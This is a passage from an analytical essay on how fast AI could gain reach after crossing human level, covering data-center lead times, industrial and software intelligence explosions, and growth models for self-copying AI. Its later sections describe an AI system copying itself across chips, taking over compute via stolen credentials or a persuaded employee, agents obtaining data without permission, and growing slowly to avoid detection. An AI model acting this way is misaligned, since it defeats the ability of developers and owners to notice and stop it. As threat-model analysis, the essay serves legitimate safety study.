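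The chips must also have been on order, because nobody can make 100,000 of them from scratch in four months. Lockwood reports Nvidia's claim that training started only 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. That is how long installation took once the building, the power and the chips were ready.

Doubling the number of chips at Colossus took longer than opening the site. According to Epoch AI, Colossus reached 200,000 chips on 17 February 2025, 168 days after it reached 100,000. By July, 30,000 newer chips had brought its computing power to the equivalent of 276,000 H100s. In the autumn, its estimated capacity fell by about a quarter for some weeks while xAI replaced cooling equipment.

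### Colossus 2 and the company's claims

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, claims in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, that the first cluster at a second site, Colossus 2, came online in 91 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows workers clearing land on 28 February 2025 and the first cluster operating around 19 October, 233 days later. Both figures can be right if SpaceX started counting in late July, when much of the work was already finished.

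Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives a third figure, from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, of six months to reach 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's images from early September show enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but the site's gas turbines did not yet look fully connected. SemiAnalysis also thought a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) possible three months later. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached one gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimated that it had 239 megawatts that month.

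The site has since grown to nearly that size. Epoch AI estimates its power capacity at 946 megawatts from mid-June 2026, with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, and expects it to reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. In November 2026 it ranked second in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, behind a site of about 1,037 megawatts in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic share. The order is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

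Colossus 2 added the equivalent of 834,000 H100s over 239 days between October 2025 and June 2026, or about 3,500 a day. An AI system that somehow controlled the whole project would gain roughly that many on its first day, and only because people had ordered everything long before.

### The steps and their lead times

Turning a blank wafer into advanced chips typically takes three to four months, and packaging them adds several weeks. The stacked memory beside the processor takes around half a year to make. These times apply when a factory has room for the order. A new factory takes much longer: TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and took more than three years to reach volume production. SpaceX plans to build its own chip factories with Tesla and Intel but has set no dates.

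Power equipment takes longer to get than chips. A data center that draws from the grid needs large transformers, which convert electricity from one voltage to another. The average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Power Magazine reports. According to ColoradoBiz, the wait for transformers that connect power plants to the grid was more than 160 weeks by early 2026, and the wait for high-voltage circuit breakers was 125 weeks in late 2025. Analysts at the accounting firm PwC put the wait for the largest transformers at up to four years (pv magazine USA, 2026).

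Most of that time is probably spent queueing. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the wait for a transformer at around 50 weeks in 2021, and transformers have not become much harder to make since then.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but buyers of large gas turbines also have to wait. Jaffe (2026) reports that the manufacturer GE Vernova has 116 gigawatts under contract and is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. GE Vernova (2026) expects to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to reach 30 gigawatts a year in 2030. At 20 gigawatts a year, filling its contracts would take almost six years. Colossus 2 may need about 1.3 gigawatts including cooling, which is 24 days of GE Vernova's entire output at that rate.

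The time to get a grid connection varies most. Colossus got a substantial supply within a year, while the utility in northern Virginia, where data centers are especially dense, warned in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years.

SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a 100-megawatt data center online on an empty site. SemiAnalysis found that large projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

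| Step | Time without preparation | What planning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | About 6 months, plus any queue | Order early or buy another customer's place |
| Large transformers | 2.5 to 4 years | Order early or find a site that has them |
| Large gas turbines | Up to about 5 years | Rent smaller generators |
| Grid connection | Months to 7 years | Choose a site with spare supply |
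| Construction and installation | 15 to 24 months | Reuse a building and prepare racks in advance |

Most of these steps can run side by side, so the total is roughly

T = max(t_chips, t_power, t_building) + t_installation

Suppose a company starts with nothing on order. Chips take 6 months, a transformer takes 29 and the building takes 19, all at the same time. Installation then takes another 5, so the project takes 34 months. An AI system that planned the construction perfectly and cut the building time to 10 months would not shorten the project, because the transformer would still arrive in month 29. If the company already owned a transformer, the project would take 24 months, which matches the industry benchmark. xAI finished Colossus in four months because it had shortened every one of these steps.

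Planning mostly moves the waiting to an earlier date. It can also move one customer ahead of another, as when a rich buyer pays for somebody else's delivery slot, but then the other customer waits longer and no more transformers get made. To raise total output, manufacturers need more factories and trained workers. Better engineering could shorten even these steps over some years, and an AI system might contribute a lot to that, but it could not get a wafer through hundreds of processing steps overnight.

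### Taking over existing capacity

In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips (Quartz, 2026). xAI had taken 15 months to build that capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement, because the companies had promised access within the month.

Hardware limits account for little of even those weeks. The site held about 230,000 chips, enough for at least 115,000 copies of the larger Qwen model from Palisade's experiments. If every new copy sent the weights on over a 10-gigabit connection, the copies would fill the site in 27 minutes, after 17 doublings, not counting the time to start the software. At the success rate Palisade measured, though, the same model would make about 270 copies in a day.

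To use chips that are already installed, an AI system would need control of the software that decides what each chip runs. It could be given that control as part of its job, or get it by stealing credentials or persuading an employee. The system would then be limited by access, as with CrowdStrike's update channel, rather than by the time it takes to build new capacity.

The owner and the customers would have good reasons to notice. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for capacity at both sites, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). If 115,000 unknown copies pushed out the work Anthropic was paying for, its staff would probably see the failures within minutes. A system that took one percent of the chips, or used idle ones, might go unnoticed much longer. One percent of the chips would run about 1,150 copies, still more than four times as many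 as in the Palisade calculation.

Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Reclaiming the capacity lawfully could therefore take nearly as long as building the first Colossus, although someone at the site could cut the power in moments.

Unlike building new capacity, redirecting existing capacity is limited by the number of chips already in the world, but this limit hardly matters on the first day. Even at Colossus 2's record pace, a day of construction adds computing power equal to only about 1.3 percent of Colossus 1's.

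### The industrial explosion

Over longer periods, construction could speed up. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could lead to robots and factories that build more robots and factories, so that physical production grows faster and faster. They expect this to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and to go more slowly than the improvement of AI, because software is quicker to copy than machines.

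In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI systems direct human workers. They estimate that the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average worker, and that expert guidance could bring most people close to that level. Including the effects of better-run companies and more people moving into manual work, they estimate a total gain of about ten times. One commenter doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since many office workers might prefer unemployment to a factory job.

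The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect a doubling time on the order of one year with present physical technology but abundant AI labor. In the third stage, very small machines take over, because small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In this argument, these times are rough guides to how fast complex machines might eventually multiply. A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discusses the case for weekly doubling.

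Judging by present factories, the one-year figure looks ambitious but possible. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) found that a new factory takes at best 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. A factory that took nine months to build would have three months left to produce everything the next one needs. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, doubling about every eight months, but this was partly because carmakers converted existing plants.

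Denain and Rivière also looked for parts whose supply would limit robot production. The current supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, is enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times the 2025 output. They think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. This estimate assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots, so an industrial explosion could go faster.

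The most common objection to Forethought's argument is that robots need energy and raw materials, whose prices would rise sharply as demand grew. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and mined more efficiently. That record is encouraging, but those economies took decades to double. If the stock of machines doubled every year, mines and power plants would have to expand as quickly, and opening a mine commonly takes more than ten years.

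Another commenter pointed out that a solar panel needs about a year to collect the energy used to make it, so a factory running on solar power could not double much faster than that. Someone replied that this applies to today's panels, and that duckweed, a water plant that also runs on sunlight, doubles within days. Duckweed's growth supports the long-run estimate but not a fast start, since nobody yet knows how to build panels that grow like it.

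Others thought the estimate too slow, because an AI system that could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory in a few days would hardly need the first two stages. That objection depends on the mail-order argument and its poorly supported assumption that new machines would work with almost no rounds of testing.

Weekly doubling also has a problem of scale. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If b is the number of doublings this takes, then going from yearly to weekly doubling requires the stock of robots to grow by a factor of

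52^b

The number of industrial robots would have to grow from about 5 million today to 260 million if b is 1. If b is 3, the figure Davidson and Hadshar give for the economy as a whole, it would have to reach about 700 billion, or 85 for every person on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar recognize that the planet might run out of room first. Weekly doubling therefore seems to require either unusually fast learning or research that greatly improves robots before anyone has built many of them.

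By the growth formula, the increase in a single day is

g = 2^(1/d) − 1

with d in days. The table applies this to a stock of 5 million robots.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in one day | Robots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | 0.03% | 1,600 |
| 1 year | Forethought's estimate for robot factories | 0.19% | 9,500 |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 1.7% | 83,000 |
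| 1 week | Forethought's later discussion | 10.4% | 520,000 |

The first row is close to actual production, which Denain and Rivière put at about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, or 1,560 a day. If physical capacity doubled in one year, it would grow by about 0.2 percent on the first day. An AI system that acted today would start from the first row, because no factory can yet build another factory without people.

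## What the limits imply for takeoff speed and early impact

Researchers use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Their estimates of its length range from hours to decades, partly because some researchers are thinking of the AI's abilities and others of its effects on the world. A stock of robots that doubles every year grows by about 0.2 percent in a day, but an AI system does not need new robots to improve.

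### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom measured a takeoff from when AI roughly matches people to when it greatly exceeds them. He called it fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both end points "very slippery" because people disagree about what either kind of AI could do.

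Tom Davidson of Forethought chose end points that are easier to define. In his 2023 model, takeoff starts when AI could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work, weighted by value, and ends when it could do all of it. According to a lay explanation on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his central estimate for this period is about three years, with AI well beyond human level within another year.

An AI system may be able to do more on its first day than people use it for. Davidson distinguishes *capability takeoff*, the speed at which AI systems become more capable around and above human level, from *impact takeoff*, the speed at which their effects on the world grow in the same period. He guessed that companies would need about ten years to put such systems to work in nearly all economic tasks, because firms reorganize slowly, workers resist, and people hesitate to hand over decisions.

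Delays from banks, couriers, repair crews and transformer factories mostly slow an AI's impact rather than its takeoff. A company trying to develop better algorithms already has the chips, electricity and data it needs in its data centers, so an AI agent doing research there does not have to wait for a payment to settle or a parcel to arrive. If the agent finds a better algorithm, the company can run it on the same chips. The outside delays apply again when somebody wants to use the improved AI to treat patients or run a factory.

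Davidson thinks the order could reverse if AI systems pursued goals of their own. Their impact would stay modest while people decided where to use them, and it could jump once the systems concluded that together they could overpower people. Regulations and cautious managers would no longer slow them much. They would still need machines and materials, so the size of the jump would depend on how much reach people had already given them.

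### The software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips stayed the same. They call such acceleration a *software intelligence explosion*, where software means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its training data and methods.

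Eth and Davidson start from the fact that software is already improving fast. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of fixed ability has recently halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain some of that. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months for both training and running models.

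Eth and Davidson then suppose that AI systems can do everything a remote researcher at an AI company does. Once one such system exists, there will soon be a great many, because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy. The chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. They expect this number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

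Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a count of copies can exaggerate the workforce. If the first automated researchers needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. But the cost of running them would keep falling, so this would probably delay the effect by months or a few years. Eth and Davidson guess that, with the extra labor, efficiency might double every month or two.

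Whether progress then accelerates or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. To double software once, that total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

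q = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, q is less than 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
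| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Historical estimates of r vary a lot. For image recognition, Epoch AI found 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. It found 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic problem. After adding improvements that these measures miss, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lower that range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical figures come from a time when researchers kept getting more chips.

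That range is too wide to tell us much, since a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at one end and a little over three months at the other. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately prevents it. They also expect r to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

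Even with an r of 3, a first doubling that takes a month improves the software by only 2.3 percent in the first 24 hours. All ten doublings would fit into two days only if the first took about 18 hours. This kind of software explosion is therefore a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, although it would seem very sudden to most people.

### Experiments and training time

The main objection is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research computation for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a few thousand automated researchers might use all the chips while millions of others waited to run experiments.

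Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can often learn from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Automated researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before it started and stop it once the result was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model.

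Cheap experiments help only if they still show what researchers need to know. Eth and Davidson concede that tests on small models may become less informative as the best models grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training computation T like this:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The formula is deliberately exaggerated, but a 2025 study by Gundlach and others found that past algorithmic progress was faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers may have looked mainly for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other methods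 and find them. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips was inconclusive, so the objection remains open.

Training the largest models also takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if the figure is 75 percent. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain would multiply the time to strongly superhuman AI by one to three. That seems a reasonable answer as long as progress can continue while developers use some of it to shorten runs.

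### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI companies had enough experience with research agents for economists to attempt a first measurement. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort. They set it at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The term b is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. The term c measures how much the index rises as algorithms improve. They put it at about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product exceeds 1 only if b is greater than about 0.15,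 meaning that each extra point on the index adds more than about 15 percent to research effort.

The paper estimates the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is too little for the feedback to sustain itself. Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to meet the threshold.

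The fourfold figure comes from a survey and is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think recent models add more per point than earlier ones did. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The fourfold figure comes from a survey described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the median answer was four times. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company warns that counting lines of code overstates productivity.

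Anthropic also tested the model's judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in the wrong direction and asked the model what to do next. A second model, which was shown how the work had ended, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the second model rated the suggestion better only about 20 percent of the time.

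In September 2026, OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, which includes details of how its research team uses coding agents (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said it now had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models, and it shows AI taking over more of the work without yet replacing the people who direct it.

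An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may improve fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. These abilities help most with improving algorithms, so the feedback could become strong while AI remained poor at much of the work in the wider economy. The result would be a fast capability takeoff, at least in some fields, with a slow impact takeoff.

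### Physical technology as a yardstick

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past two decades, the fields would make in each calendar year.

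People who expect a fast takeoff think Y would stay low for some months while the AI improved itself, then become enormous, with centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI progress will accelerate only once machines also do the physical work of producing chips and equipment. They expect Y to rise earlier and more gradually, though they still think the world would become unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect Y to rise only modestly, or think AI will be needed just to maintain the present pace.

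Amodei's guess of a tenfold speed-up in biology is a Y of 10. A century of progress in one week is a Y of about 5,200, or about 14 years of progress a day. In the experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a round of automated laboratory work took about 20 days. If AI needed as many rounds of experiments as people do, a Y of 5,200 would require each round to finish in less than six minutes. A value that high is plausible only if AI can do without nearly all the experiments.

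Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that predictions like these combine two claims. The first, which it considers quite plausible, is that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that enough very capable AI workers could build technologies such as molecular machines within a few years. Epoch AI says hardly anyone has studied the second claim, because researchers have asked how good the AI might be and neglected how hard each technology is to develop.

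Epoch AI suggests that researchers define one technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and what machines they control, and then estimate the time needed. It knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor and found that it could double within weeks. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as evidence that such studies can succeed, because he calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, but it admits that it chose only successful examples.

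Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, researchers can study the hypothetical case of a billion AI systems that only match top human experts. If those systems could build a technology in a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Their failure wouldn't rule the technology out, since smarter systems might find a method that the experts would miss.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this dispute with a time traveler who takes the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the plans were perfect and the Romans were willing to help, they would need centuries to build up the coal, steel, aluminum and chip industries first. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that a superintelligence would not follow that sequence, and might design robots or microorganisms to replace most of it. Such a shortcut is possible in principle, but how plausible it is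 depends on the technology, which is a good reason to study technologies one by one.

Cotra's measure can't do that, because it is an average. If nine fields continued at the normal pace and a tenth made 91 years of progress in a year, Y would be 10 whether the tenth field was weapons or batteries, but the consequences would be very different. Her measure is still useful for judging how much the world would change for people outside AI companies, which an AI model's test scores do not show.

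### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent thinking and 10 waiting for an approval. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. The waiting still takes 10 days, so the whole project takes 10.9 days and is about 9.2 times as fast as before.

In general, let p be the share of the original time that speeds up and s the factor by which it does. The old time is 1 and the new time is (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall speed-up is

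S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share that speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

If AI does 90 percent of a project a hundred times faster than people would, the whole project goes 9.2 times faster. If the AI is a million times faster, the project still goes only 10 times faster. But if AI does 99 percent of the work at the hundredfold speed, the project goes 50 times faster. Once AI is reasonably fast, a project therefore speeds up more when AI takes over another kind of work than when it thinks faster. Eth and Davidson make a similar calculation for AI research. When AI can do 95 percent of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much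 effort.

The same arithmetic can end a burst of progress in AI software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two processes whose compute requirements add together. If each accounts for half of the total and AI improves only one, the system's efficiency can at most double.

The formula assumes that extra work of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. Davidson's 2023 model is less strict. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called ρ (rho), and in the present notation their equation becomes

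S = ((1 − p) + p × s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −1, this is the same as Amdahl's law. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson uses −0.5, based on the most similar cases in economics. For p = 0.9 and s = 100, that raises the speed-up from 9.2 to about 28. A value of −0.5 may suit research, where careful thought can partly replace experiments. It suits a data center that lacks a high-voltage transformer less well, because better planning cannot replace the transformer.

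Both versions can mislead if AI removes a slow step. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents spent almost two days asking dataset owners for access, then found a way to get data without permission. In the 100-day example, suppose the AI finds a route that needs no approval but would take 20 more days of thinking at the old speed. The AI does the resulting 110 days of thinking in 1.1 days, a speed-up of 91, although the formula gave a maximum of 10. The formula limits the speed-up of one particular plan, so anyone who uses it to rule out a fast outcome also has to show that no other plan avoids the slow step.

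It can also be too optimistic, because speeding up some tasks may create more work for the slower ones. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. If reviewing a project's code took 10 days and the AI produced eight times as much code, the review could take 80 days.

### Estimating early impact as a range

An estimate of first-day reach needs a starting reach R₀, a doubling time d and a ceiling K. It also needs the *preparation time*, meaning the hours between the system's first act and the start of growth, and the *response time*, the hours until people stop the growth. The number of hours available for growth is

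h = (the smaller of 24 and the response time) − preparation time

or zero if the result is negative. Reach at the end of the day is then

R = the smaller of R₀ × 2^(h/d) and K

R₀ includes any preparation before the clock starts. The table gives three guesses for a model that copies itself, with doubling times close to those calculated from Palisade's experiments.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
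| Starting copies | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Preparation time | 12 hours | 6 hours | none |
| Doubling time | 8 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Response time | 20 hours | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |
| Ceiling | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies after 24 hours | 2 | 640 | 100,000 |

The results differ by a factor of 50,000, although none of the inputs is absurd. We can change one input at a time in the middle case, which produces 640 copies. Starting with 100 copies instead of 10 raises the total to 6,400, removing the preparation time raises it to 2,560, and halving the doubling time raises it to the ceiling of 10,000. If people stop the growth after 12 hours, the total is only 40. Raising the ceiling tenfold changes nothing. For a system like this one, knowing how fast people would respond is more useful than a better count of the world's chips.

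The low guesses are unlikely to all be right, and so are the high ones. Davidson's takeoff model therefore draws a value for each of its 16 main parameters at random from a range, and repeats the simulation many times. The same method works here, but the inputs should be correlated. A more capable system would probably prepare faster, double faster and find more hosts, so independent draws would make extreme outcomes look too rare.

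An attack's impact depends on the damage per machine as well as the number of machines reached. The CrowdStrike outage cost roughly $640 per machine and NotPetya about $500,000. At those rates, an attack on 640 machines would cost between $410,000 and $320 million. Both figures come from unusual events, so the true range is probably wider.

The growth part of the estimate hardly matters for an AI service whose agents can already run commands on millions of computers. For such a service, the estimate should focus on what the agents are allowed to do, how soon someone would notice misuse, and how quickly the company could shut the agents down.

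### Slow growth and safety

A small number of copies after one day is weak evidence that a system is safe. For example, two systems could both start with 10 copies. The first doubles every six hours but can find only 1,000 suitable hosts, while the second doubles every three days and has enough hosts to keep growing. After a day, the first has 160 copies and the second has 12 or 13. After 30 days, the first has reached its limit of 1,000 and the second has about 10,000. Whether people can contain the second depends on how fast they can find and remove copies, which they can't tell from the first day's count.

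A system might also grow slowly on purpose to avoid detection, adding one host a week or staying within its permissions while its users connected it to more equipment. Meanwhile, its developer could make it much more capable. If software improvements doubled its effective computing power every month, a system that failed to break into a network in January might succeed in June with 32 times as much, even if the network had not changed.

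### Fast reach and decisive advantage

A system that reaches millions of machines in an hour does not necessarily gain what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Cotra describes as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else. The Slammer worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes, and CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, but the owners got control back. To keep an advantage, an attacker has to hold on to the machines while people disconnect, repair and replace them, or achieve something irreversible before they do.

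Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it brought a lead of centuries in weapons technology. By her yardstick, the technological lead is roughly the lead in time multiplied by Y. If Y is 10, a six-month lead in AI becomes a five-year lead in technology, which would be a serious military advantage but would hardly make resistance pointless for a country with nuclear weapons. A 200-year lead would require a Y of 400. Whether Y could get that high depends on how quickly AI could develop and build new physical technology, which Epoch AI says hardly anyone has studied.

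An attacker might not need new technology if it already had soldiers, weapons or loyal officials. Cutting a rival's power and communications for six hours could greatly help an army waiting at the border. An AI system that could cause the same outage but had nobody to act for it would gain much less from it.
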